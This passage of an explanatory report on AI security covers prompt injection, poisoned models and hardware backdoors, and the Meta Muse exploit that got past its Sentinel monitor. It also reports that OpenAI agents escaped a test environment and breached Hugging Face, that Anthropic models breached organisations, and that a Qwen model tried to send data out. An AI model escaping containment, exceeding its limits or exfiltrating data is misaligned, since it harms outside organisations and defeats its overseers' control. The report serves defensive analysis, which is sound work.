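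Newer models resist well-known attacks. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that none of 31 public attacks had hijacked this Chinese open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The test covered four malicious tasks, with instructions planted in emails, calendar entries or documents. CAISI then used an automated system that kept revising its attacks to suit each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models. This second test was narrow, with one malicious task, one place to plant the text and five runs. Even so, a buyer who saw only the first result would have overestimated the model's security.

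Gray Swan has kept repeating its contest for the same reason. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026. It includes CAISI among the partners under its newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### Why a low rate is not safety

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

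P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends one planted email to each of 500 employees has a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, of hijacking at least one agent. Even at 0.5%, the lowest rate in the contest, the chance is about 92%. The attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails and may need only one success to steal the file.

Real attempts are not independent and equally likely to succeed, as the formula assumes. When CAISI repeated attacks on five malicious tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Under the formula, even a task with a 10% chance per attempt would have reached 93%, and one with a 57% chance would have been practically certain to succeed. On some of the tasks, the same attack must have failed repeatedly.

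The contest results also suggest that the formula can exaggerate the danger for a system with few weak spots. Claude Opus 4.5 faced an average of about 320 attempts in each of 37 scenarios. If every attempt had had a 0.5% chance of success and participants had spread their efforts evenly, they should have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13.

The average can also understate the danger, because a skilled attacker may succeed more often. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of participants had an outsized effect on the results. An attacker can also rehearse on a private copy of the same agent until an attack works, then use it once on the victim. The 99.3% is better read as a warning about scale than as a forecast for any particular organisation. To find the real figure, an owner needs to test the agent as deployed, with repeated attempts, and measure the success rate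 for each harmful action separately. CAISI recommends the same, because an average can hide a rare but disastrous action among many harmless ones.

### Compromised models, packages and add-ons

Prompt injection works only if the agent reads the attacker's text. An attacker who compromises the AI supply chain can instead get the system's owner to install a malicious component.

One way to take over an AI agent is to corrupt the model it runs on. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a 2026 brief from the America First Policy Institute, Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood list five weaknesses at AI developers that could let an attacker corrupt a model before release: disloyal or coerced staff, poor cybersecurity, insecure data centres, careless filtering of training data, and unreliable checks on the finished model. They argue that adversaries who try will succeed. That is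 a stronger claim than the poisoning experiments support, since those planted limited behaviours in fairly small models. But the list shows that attackers have options besides poisoned web pages, including a well-placed insider, who would not have to get anything past the filters.

Attackers can also alter a model after its owner has installed it. In August 2026 Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, fixed a flaw in NemoClaw, its software for running agents. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) explains that a malicious web page could reach the model server on the user's machine and make a lasting change to the model behind the agent. This supports Smith and Ingram's view that intruders may find direct tampering easier than deception. Unlike most weaknesses in models, this one could be fixed with an ordinary patch.

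Agents depend on other people's software too. Criminals have published malicious packages disguised as legitimate software for AI developers, the security company Kaspersky told Khaleej Times in *AI agents could be tricked into accessing sensitive UAE government data* (2026). Kaspersky's Vladislav Tushkanov also described malicious "skills", add-ons that package instructions and tools for a particular job. A skill can hide harmful code or tell the agent to download and run a file. The second kind is a prompt injection that the owner has installed and, in effect, approved. A scanner looking for malicious code may miss it because the harmful part is a sentence in plain English. Tushkanov advises watching for the download itself, which conventional security tools can still detect.

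Owners can guard against some of this by checking a package's digital fingerprint, which shows whether anyone has changed the package since its publisher released it. This check does not help if the publisher is the attacker or built on a model that was already corrupt.

### Altered hardware

Weights sit in a computer's memory while a model runs, so an attacker who can change the memory can change the model. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed this with GPUHammer, an attack on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models. The attack repeatedly reads certain memory cells until electrical interference flips a bit, a stored 0 or 1, in nearby cells. A single flipped bit can damage a model if it is in a weight's exponent, the part of the number that sets its scale (University of Toronto, *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*). In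 a common 16-bit format, such a flip can turn a weight of 0.1 into about 6,554. The damage cut one model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%, The Hacker News (2025) reported.

GPU owners could stop GPUHammer by switching on error correction, which detects and repairs flipped bits. This worked for about a year, but in August 2026 the research-computing consortium OSG (2026) warned that a newer attack, GPUThor, overwhelms error correction by flipping several bits at once. A related attack, GDDRHammer, can take over the whole host computer if the IOMMU, a protection that limits the memory each device can reach, is off. Schneier notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that the IOMMU is off by default.

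GPUHammer damages a model so badly that its owner would soon notice. In October 2026, the US security company Eclypsium demonstrated a subtler attack, in which the model keeps working but gives answers the attacker wants. According to CNN, which had exclusive access to the research, Eclypsium remotely altered the weights of a model on an Nvidia computing platform, greatly raising the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, the model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The change took less than a minute, and nothing would have alerted the user.

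The attack has demanding requirements. The attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches either a data processing unit (a chip that helps run a data centre) or a baseboard management controller (a small computer for managing a server remotely). Certain security settings must also be off. From the data processing unit, the attacker can then read and rewrite the server's memory, including the model's weights.

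Nvidia replied that it had found nothing in the scenarios that was new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effectiveness depends on how owners configure them. Two outside hardware specialists who reviewed the work for CNN found it credible, and one called it fundamentally the same as other attacks through direct memory access. Eclypsium has a commercial interest, since its *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* promotes its service that checks such equipment for tampering. The technique is old and owners can block it, but an owner who has left the protections off could be running an altered model without knowing.

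How often attackers could meet those conditions is unclear. Another researcher, HD Moore, disclosed several vulnerabilities in baseboard management controllers in the summer of 2026, any of which could provide a way in. Many operators also seem to configure their servers carelessly, without knowing what they have left open. The security firm Lava found more than 2,000 servers exposing a GPU monitoring tool to the internet without requiring a login, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). Those servers reported over 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organisations. Lava also found a flaw in the tool that would let an outsider crash it, and perhaps slow the server, but not rewrite weights.

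A dishonest chip maker could attack a model through the hardware it supplies, without breaking into the system. *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how university researchers in Tennessee and Florida split a backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it. They changed the weights of at most three neurons to produce unusually high values when a trigger appeared in a picture. A small circuit in the chip detected those values and forced the wrong answer. In the simplest version of the attack, the model misclassified every picture with the trigger on the malicious chip but fewer than 1% of them on a normal chip, so two standard backdoor scanners found nothing wrong. The attacker must control both the model and the chip, which most criminals can't do, though perhaps a state with influence over a supplier could. A buyer could catch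 the backdoor only by testing the model and the chip together, and even then would have to find the trigger.

### Defences and what they cost

The port authority has four main ways to protect its agent from planted text, and each would make the agent less useful.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions that its current task requires. Summarising email doesn't require searching files or sending messages, so an agent limited to that task could not have carried out the planted instructions. Least privilege also limits attacks by users themselves. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan contest in which a user persuaded an assistant to open another patient's medical records. If the records system had accepted only requests about the logged-in patient, the attack would have failed whatever the model wrote. The drawback is inconvenience,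 because the officer wants an agent that can handle a whole errand, and somebody has to work out in advance which permissions each errand needs.

A second defence separates trusted instructions from untrusted data outside the model, since the model can't reliably do so itself. A conventional program could fix the plan (fetch the mail, summarise it, show the summary) before any outside text arrives. The planted passage might then distort the summary, but it could not add a step that sends a file. Dziemian and colleagues recommend such designs because training models to resist attacks has not been enough. However, a fixed plan makes an agent less flexible. It cannot "deal with whatever the supplier needs", because the next step would depend on what the supplier wrote. A fixed plan also doesn't ensure that the data is true. If the agent pays invoices, an attacker can still supply a false account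 number.

Human approval lets a person check the model's request before the system acts on it. It would have worked for the port if the officer had seen a notice that the agent was about to send the patrol schedule to a stranger. But approvals take time, and someone who has clicked "yes" 40 times in a morning may not read the next request. The reviewer also needs the right information. In the contest, attackers often got agents to hide what they had done, and Dziemian and colleagues consider full activity logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. An approval notice should therefore take the recipient and file name directly from the tool request, not from the agent's description.

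Isolation means running the agent in a closed environment, away from real files, passwords and the open internet. It is the only one of the four defenses that also gives much protection against a malicious add-on, since code running there has little to steal. However, an isolated agent cannot read today's email or update the live database, and someone has to move its work out of the environment. If that work is a program in which an attacker has hidden a flaw, the flaw gets out too.

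Organisations can combine these measures with monitoring. Abu Dhabi's government is putting more than 50 public bodies under common protections. It told Khaleej Times that it relies on observing and auditing agents, limiting what they can do and being able to shut them down. Monitoring reduces agents' usefulness less than the other measures do, but it may detect an attack too late, since an agent can send a file in seconds.

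Rescorla writes that nobody knows how to secure agents completely, and that the best current practice is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage. The test results support him. Every model in the contest failed, and Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to a defence have defeated several defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. One reason to expect the problem to last is that a useful agent has to let outside text influence what it does, and the words alone don't show whether a request is legitimate. "Please send me the schedule" may be a fair request from a colleague and an attack from a stranger.

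No complete defence is known. One may still be possible, though theorists have begun to establish limits on what guardrails can do. Owners can rule out particular harms with near certainty if they give up the function that makes those harms possible. For example, the port authority could let its agent read mail from strangers in one session and send files outside the organisation in another, but never allow both in the same session or let text from the first carry over into the second.

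## What has happened to deployed AI systems so far?

Attackers have stolen data from deployed AI systems, run them at their owners' expense and used them to attack other organisations. In most known thefts, they got in with stolen credentials or through ordinary software flaws. Prompt injection often works in tests, but most of the publicly known cases are demonstrations by researchers.

The table lists the main cases that became public between 2024 and December 2026. They include demonstrations, in which researchers attacked a product to show a weakness, and real cases, which involved people or organisations that had not agreed to take part in a test.

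| Date | System | Weakness | Who acted | Known harm | Demonstration or real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Models on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service | Leaked cloud keys, then jailbreaks | Criminals | Owners' accounts ran illicit sex chatbots | Real |
| 2025 | Public chatbots | Reliance on unvetted web pages | Pro-Russian Pravda network | Chatbots cited its sites; effect disputed | Real |
| June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Prompt injection by email | Aim Security | None known | Demonstration |
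| September 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Code | Jailbreak | Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | A few break-ins among about 30 targets | Real |
| February 2026 | OpenClaw agent | Prompt injection and link previews | PromptArmor | None known | Demonstration |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents under test | Escape from a closed test environment | The agents, with no outside attacker | Breach of Hugging Face | Real |
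| July to November 2026 | Companies that run models for others | Breached servers, logging, misrouted prompts | Unknown intruders, resellers, a model developer | Theft and unauthorised reading of prompts | Real, found through a test |
| August 2026 | LiteLLM gateway | Compromised gateway software | Unknown intruder | Theft of keys and passwords | Real |
| October 2026 | Shared Meta Muse chats | Links that anyone could find | Claroc | About 6,800 chats open to strangers | Demonstration |
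| November 2026 | Microsoft's Agent Framework | Stolen publishing credentials | Unknown intruder | Three known victims | Real |
| November 2026 | Meta Muse | Malicious web page and software flaws | NebuSec | None known | Demonstration |
| December 2026 | Agents using Alibaba Cloud | Prompts inside error messages | Alibaba Cloud | No agent known to have sent data | Real |

### Agents that researchers hijacked

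EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files to answer employees' questions. The security company Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee, and Copilot might retrieve the message later while answering an unrelated question. Copilot could then put private data into a web address that the employee's browser loaded automatically. The attack resembled the hypothetical attack on the port authority, but it did not need a tool for sending files or a click from the victim. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

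PromptArmor, another security company, found a similar way to steal data from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw AI Agent Flaws Could Enable Prompt Injection and Data Exfiltration* (2026) explains that messaging apps such as Telegram fetch a preview of any link in a message. An attacker could plant text that made the agent write a link to the attacker's site with private data in it, and the app would send the data there when it fetched the preview. In March 2026 China's national computer emergency team warned of OpenClaw's weak default settings, and Chinese authorities moved to restrict its use in government agencies and state-run enterprises.

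The demonstration against Meta Muse went further. Meta launched Muse in September 2026 as a personal agent that works through its user's online accounts and can make purchases. As Rescorla recommends, its designers assumed that an attacker might take over the agent. They gave each user's agent its own cloud machine, kept passwords out of the agent's reach, and sent its outgoing traffic through a monitor called Sentinel.

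In November the security company NebuSec showed how a single web page could get past these protections. The attack had three stages, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*:

1. The agent exported the malicious page as a document, and a flaw in its built-in browser let the page run the attacker's code.
2. A weakness in Sentinel let that code send the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server. The code could also alter the memories.
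3. Flaws in the Linux operating system gave the researchers full control of the machine, including the stored passwords and Sentinel itself.

The user was not asked for approval. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) adds that the researchers did not reach the shared server or any other user's machine, so the attack they demonstrated endangered only one user. NebuSec says Meta fixed everything before publication. TechRadar found no reports of real abuse, but The Hacker News notes that NebuSec did not say whether anyone had taken user data before the fixes.

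Muse's model did little in this attack except open a stranger's page, which it is designed to do. The browser, the monitor and the operating system all had flaws that engineers could patch. It is still sensible to assume that the model will misbehave, but the protection depends on how secure the software confining the model is.

Muse had earlier exposed users' private details without being hijacked. When a user created a link to share a conversation, Muse built the link's address from the conversation's title. Public internet records list such addresses, so researchers at the company Claroc found about 6,800 shared chats with a simple search. Engadget's *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* reports that some contained a loan application or details from a bank's fraud alert. Meta suspended the feature.

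### Alibaba Cloud's messages to its customers' agents

In December 2026, Alibaba planted prompts for AI agents in its own cloud service. A developer in China was using an agent to query his Alibaba Cloud account through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some queries began to return a long block of English text instructing the agent to report the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the project's location, and the agent's own task, instructions and tools.

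The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes how the developer checked whether somebody had tampered with his connection. The replies carried a valid security certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own address, and they also appeared when he used a different program that identified itself exactly as the official tool did. *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that changing the version number or computer type in that identification brought back normal replies. These tests ran on one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the result, but Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent the prompts.

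The company called the prompts a countermeasure against automated abuse and said a high rate of requests had triggered them. It promised to reserve countermeasures for proven malicious use and to stop sending them as prompts. Its explanation is incomplete, because the developer also received the text after a single request. He sent nothing back, and there is no evidence that any other customer's agent did, but Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data.

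A company may have good reason to detect abusive software, but it could have refused the requests without asking for a customer's email address. The case also shows that prompt injection can come from a cloud provider, which an agent's owner has good reason to trust, and not only from a stranger's email or an obscure website. A valid certificate confirms who sent a reply but doesn't show whether the reply contains injected instructions.

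### Two million traceable secrets

Many applications send a user's prompt to a router such as OpenRouter rather than directly to the company that made the model. The router chooses an inference provider, a company that runs models for others. The prompt may pass through several resellers on the way, and each can read it.

The security company Dragos tested what happened to those prompts. Its team, led by HD Moore, sent nearly two million of them between July and November 2026. Each contained canaries, which are fake secrets that reveal a theft when someone uses them. The canaries included private web addresses, passwords and working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. The team sent each canary once, to a single provider, so if anyone used it, the team knew which prompt had leaked and which provider had received it (Hackaday, 2026).

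*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported breaches at three providers, theft of prompts, and disregard for "Zero Data Retention", a setting that should prevent providers from storing prompts. At one provider, the intruder copied every request as it arrived. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, the thieves in the largest case took a couple of hundred Amazon keys, tested some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests. Real customers' prompts passed through the same systems, so the thieves almost certainly copied those too.

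Other leaks involved no break-in. Some resellers logged every prompt, and someone later used credentials contained in those prompts. A Chinese AI developer's systems opened the private web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including some sent through US providers. One address turned up in a company's internal chat in China. The Chinese developer MiniMax said an automated security system had logged and opened such links, and that it had switched this off.

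OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers, withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (the access points for particular models) and notified affected customers. Some of these withdrawals were precautionary, so 125 is not a count of the endpoints that leaked. OpenRouter said its own systems were not breached.

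ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* identifies Together AI, Phala and Novita as the three providers that OpenRouter removed, and summarises their explanations. Together AI said an AI coding agent had exposed a password on the code-sharing site GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored prompts from June and July. Phala said an attacker had compromised a server that was processing requests to a DeepSeek model. Novita said a routing error had sent some prompts to MiniMax between May and November. OpenRouter links to the three companies' notices, but by 1 December it had not named the providers it removed, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

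Dragos sells security services and benefits from such findings, but the providers' admissions and OpenRouter's response support the main ones. The test detects only thieves who use the canary keys, and would miss anyone who copied the prompts just for their contents, so the true number of breaches is hard to estimate.

### Other thefts from AI systems

The providers' troubles are part of a longer pattern of criminals attacking the accounts and software around a model. In 2024, the security company Permiso investigated thefts of keys to Bedrock, the Amazon service through which customers run AI models. Permiso then deliberately leaked one of its own keys. An attacker took it within minutes, and over two days it was used to make more than 75,000 requests, nearly all for sexual role-play and some involving child abuse. According to Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army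 of AI Sex Bots* (2024), the attacker first got in with the key, then used jailbreaks to get the models to comply.

Keys are also concentrated in gateways, programs that connect an organisation's applications to several AI models. Microsoft (2026) investigated an intrusion through a gateway called LiteLLM in August 2026. The intruder's code searched the gateway's memory for model keys, database logins and the gateway's master key. One such break-in can give an attacker access to every model the organisation uses.

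In November somebody used stolen Microsoft credentials to publish two malicious versions of Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents. People download the package about 41,000 times a week, but the malicious versions were available for only about an hour. They stole passwords and keys from any computer that installed them, and the attacker sent these to a public web page. The security company Wiz found three real victims there, but the page kept only 50 entries, so there may have been others. Hackaday adds that the attacker's software identified itself as an AI hacking tool called Cairn. Although the attacker used AI and targeted AI software, the weakness was in how Microsoft guarded its publishing credentials.

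### Attempts linked to states

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated that the network publishes more than three million articles a year. According to ExecutiveGov, a US news site for government contractors, a study in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described the network as a coordinated attempt to get AI models to repeat Russian disinformation. ExecutiveGov also reports that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cited the network's sites.

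Audits have produced different estimates of how much effect this has had. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Later that year, researchers writing in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review tested four chatbots and found false claims in 5% of answers and links to the network in 8%. The two groups asked different questions. NewsGuard started from claims the network was known to have spread and worded some questions as a propagandist would, so its figure is a better measure of how chatbots respond to such questions than of what ordinary users see.

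The Harvard journal's researchers blamed "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mainly the network's pages. A chatbot that links to a page has usually found it by searching the web while answering, so the link does not show that the network changed the model through its training data. Developers can exclude the sites if search is the cause, but if the material has entered the training data, its influence is much harder to remove.

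The network's purpose is also uncertain. Its sites attract few human readers but publish at a volume that suits web crawlers, so some researchers suspect that AI models are the intended audience. A low-budget operation trying to rank high in search results might look much the same. The network is evidence of an attempt to fill the web with propaganda that chatbots sometimes repeat, but not of a state successfully poisoning a model.

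A campaign in September 2025 is the clearest public case of a state-linked group exploiting a weakness in a model. Anthropic said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had jailbroken its coding agent, Claude Code. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) reports that the hackers broke the work into small steps that looked legitimate and told the model it was doing routine security testing. The model then did 80% to 90% of the work in the campaign, which targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

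Anthropic said the attack succeeded in only "a small number of cases", according to The Independent's *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China*. Anthropic did not name the victims, and the public account of the model's role comes from Anthropic itself, which sells the model. The jailbreak was an attack on Claude Code, but the harm came from using it for conventional espionage against other computers.

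Governments and companies have also accused foreign suppliers of hiding unwanted behaviour in their products. *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool*, published by the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reported that a Chinese government database warned in July 2026 of a "backdoor" in Claude Code that could send a user's region and identity to remote servers without consent. The allegation concerned monitoring code in the tool, not hidden behaviour in the model's weights.

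In October the Canadian company Cohere made an allegation against its Chinese competitor Alibaba. Cohere said that when it asked one of Alibaba's Qwen models to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, the model tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. The closed test environment blocked the attempt. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, this happened in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, which could still mean up to 100 attempts a week for a service whose agents take 10 million actions a week. Cohere could not say whether the behaviour was deliberate, and neither this accusation nor the earlier one establishes that a state planted anything. Other researchers thought the model might simply have learned during training to save files on Alibaba's servers. Critics also objected that Cohere had supplied the beginning of a network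 command in some tests, though Cohere said the first attempt had occurred without such help.

### Agents that exceeded their limits

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws when the agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the system that supplied the environment with software packages. Hugging Face reconstructed the incident and counted about 17,600 actions across the escape and the break-in, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec.

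No outsider had hijacked OpenAI's agents, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face still had to stop and investigate the intrusion like any other.

Anthropic had similar failures. The news service Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. In one case, a malicious package that a model had published ran on 15 systems. The agents in these tests had hacking skills and were told to use them, so the incidents do not show how often an office assistant would behave this way. The password exposure at Together AI is closer to everyday use. The company's coding agent made a mistake that a careless employee could have made, and an outsider exploited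 it.

### When AI was the attacker's tool

In November 2026, US officials disclosed a breach of an unclassified network that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse news, social media and other open sources. Reports link the breach to ARTEX, a program that uses a language model to automate hacking. A Chinese engineer had released ARTEX that summer for authorised security testing.

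The intruders probably used ARTEX in this incident, and no public evidence suggests that they deceived or corrupted an AI system on the network. The harm could still be serious. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) explains that a record of analysts' searches could reveal US intelligence priorities without exposing any classified files.

Much about the breach remains unconfirmed. TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data* reports that the intruders took data, but Hackaday notes that nobody has officially confirmed this. Unnamed officials suspect China, which denies involvement. The FBI had warned about ARTEX 11 days before the breach became public, but its alert did not connect the program to any US agency, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*.

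Attacks by programs like ARTEX also call for different remedies than hijacked agents do. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that such programs flood their targets with attempts to exploit known flaws that the owners have not yet fixed. Fixing those flaws quickly would block many of the attempts, but would not stop an agent from obeying instructions planted in an email.

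### Is ordinary hacking still easier?

A sceptic could conclude from these cases that attackers still find ordinary hacking easier than exploiting a model, and that no state is publicly known to have caused a major incident through a flaw in a model.

The thefts support the first conclusion. Intruders reached the Bedrock accounts, the LiteLLM gateway, the inference providers and Microsoft's package through keys, servers and software. Even NebuSec's researchers, who set out to attack an AI agent, relied mainly on conventional flaws. Tools like ARTEX may widen the gap for a while, because they make ordinary hacking cheaper.

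The easier method of attack depends on where the attacker starts. Someone who has to break into a company may well begin with a leaked password. Someone who already controls text that agents read can try prompt injection with almost no effort, as Alibaba Cloud did by changing an error message. Agents with access to their users' email, money and files are also new, so criminals have had little time to learn how to profit from them. Their past preference for passwords is therefore weak evidence of what they will do once such agents are common.

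The second conclusion holds only because of the word "major". The hackers who jailbroke Claude Code exploited a weakness in a model and reportedly worked for a state, but they got into few of their targets and caused no publicly known disaster. The Pravda network may have influenced some chatbot answers, but no one has shown that it affected a government's decisions.

This is more reassuring if successful attacks are likely to become public. According to the news outlet CNA, AI companies have disclosed several escapes by their agents weeks or months late, some only after independent researchers had discovered them. Anthropic's reported breaches dated back to April but became public at the end of July. An intelligence service whose own AI system had failed would have even more reason to keep quiet, since the attacker could learn from an announcement what had worked.

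Victims may not know what has happened either. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that none of the three breached providers in the Dragos test had noticed the intruders before Dragos contacted them, although the earliest breach dated from mid-July. The Bedrock customers whom Permiso investigated could not see what the thieves had asked the models, because the service did not record prompts by default. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, a newsletter post about an attacker searching the internet for exposed AI systems, argues that organisations should now ask which of their systems attackers have already breached.

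Many ordinary intrusions come to light even though poor detection hides some of them too, so the lack of any known major attack through a model is some evidence that such attacks are rare. This evidence is weaker for attacks by states than for attacks by criminals. Criminals tend to reveal themselves by using what they steal, as the thieves did with Dragos's keys, but a spy who reads prompts or slightly distorts an analyst's summary may never need to do anything the victim would notice.

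## How could an exploited weakness become a national security incident?

A flaw in a model can harm a country only if someone acts on the model's output or lets a machine act on it, later checks fail, and the damage spreads or lasts. The four main routes for attackers are deceiving the systems that soldiers and intelligence analysts rely on, hijacking AI agents in public agencies and infrastructure, exploiting one flaw in a model that many agencies share, and stealing a model's weights.

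No publicly known attack has followed any of these routes from beginning to end. The evidence is strongest for deceived intelligence systems, because in 2026 a false AI-assisted report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, although no attacker was involved. Tests and demonstrations show that outsiders can hijack agents, but the claim that this could lead to physical damage is an inference. The argument that shared models create risk rests mainly on arithmetic. Spies have stolen AI secrets, but no public case involves the weights of a leading closed model.

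### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, US commanders received an intelligence report that wrongly said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays CNN's account of 18 September, which relied on four anonymous sources. The other press reports also rely on CNN.

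Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot to assess information about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard report, which commanders treated as ordinary intelligence. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and stopped the operation.

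A planted error could have travelled the same way. The table shows what an attacker might do at each step and what might stop it.

| Step in the ship case | What an attacker could do | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot misidentified the cargo | Plant false records or hidden instructions in public material that the chatbot reads | Record the source of every fact, and keep unvetted material apart from secret reporting |
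| The analyst accepted the answer | Choose a lie that fits what the analyst already suspects | Have a second analyst work from the original documents |
| AI turned the findings into a standard report | Nothing more, since the format hides the origin | Label AI-assisted reports and attach the evidence |
| Commanders prepared to board | Time the lie for a crisis, when there is little time to check | Require independent confirmation before any use of force |
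| Officials checked again and stopped | Plant the same lie elsewhere, so that it seems confirmed | Check against evidence the attacker could not have touched |

The first step is plausible because outsiders can alter public information without entering a military network, and convincing fakes are easy to make. In July 2026, Google briefly offered a tool in Google Earth that let anyone generate false satellite images. Within a day, fake images of fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, had appeared, according to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US Institute for Security and Technology (IST).

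Unlike a random error, a lie planted by an attacker could be chosen and timed to do harm. But the attacker would have to guess which ship an analyst would ask about and what the chatbot would read, and the secret half of the evidence might contradict the lie. RAND found many attacks on military AI infeasible for a similar reason. In an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a former leader of the CIA's digital transformation writes that such attacks "are not theoretical", but the article's military and intelligence examples are hypothetical, such as a drone that mistakes marked enemy vehicles for civilian infrastructure.

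In the ship case, CNN could not establish what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has said which checks the report went through before it reached the boarding party. It is therefore unclear whether a safeguard caught the mistake late or luck prevented the boarding. TechRadar's headline quotes one of CNN's sources, who may have overstated the danger. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says a boarding would probably have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but could have led to a wider conflict only in the wrong circumstances.

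The conditions that let the error through seem common. One of CNN's sources said such mistakes had happened before in the intelligence community, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Officials also told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking AI-generated information. Meanwhile, AI use is growing fast, and the Pentagon says more than 1.3 million of its personnel used its GenAI.mil platform within five months. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

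### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. The analyst in the ship case seems to have made an error of commission.

People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, decided otherwise.

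Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet saw ten pictures of aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the cadet then received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who did the same task in 2022.

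Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, so they understate how often people follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

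They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably overstates distrust. Judging by the number of rounds, it seems to include cases in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, so there was nothing to change.

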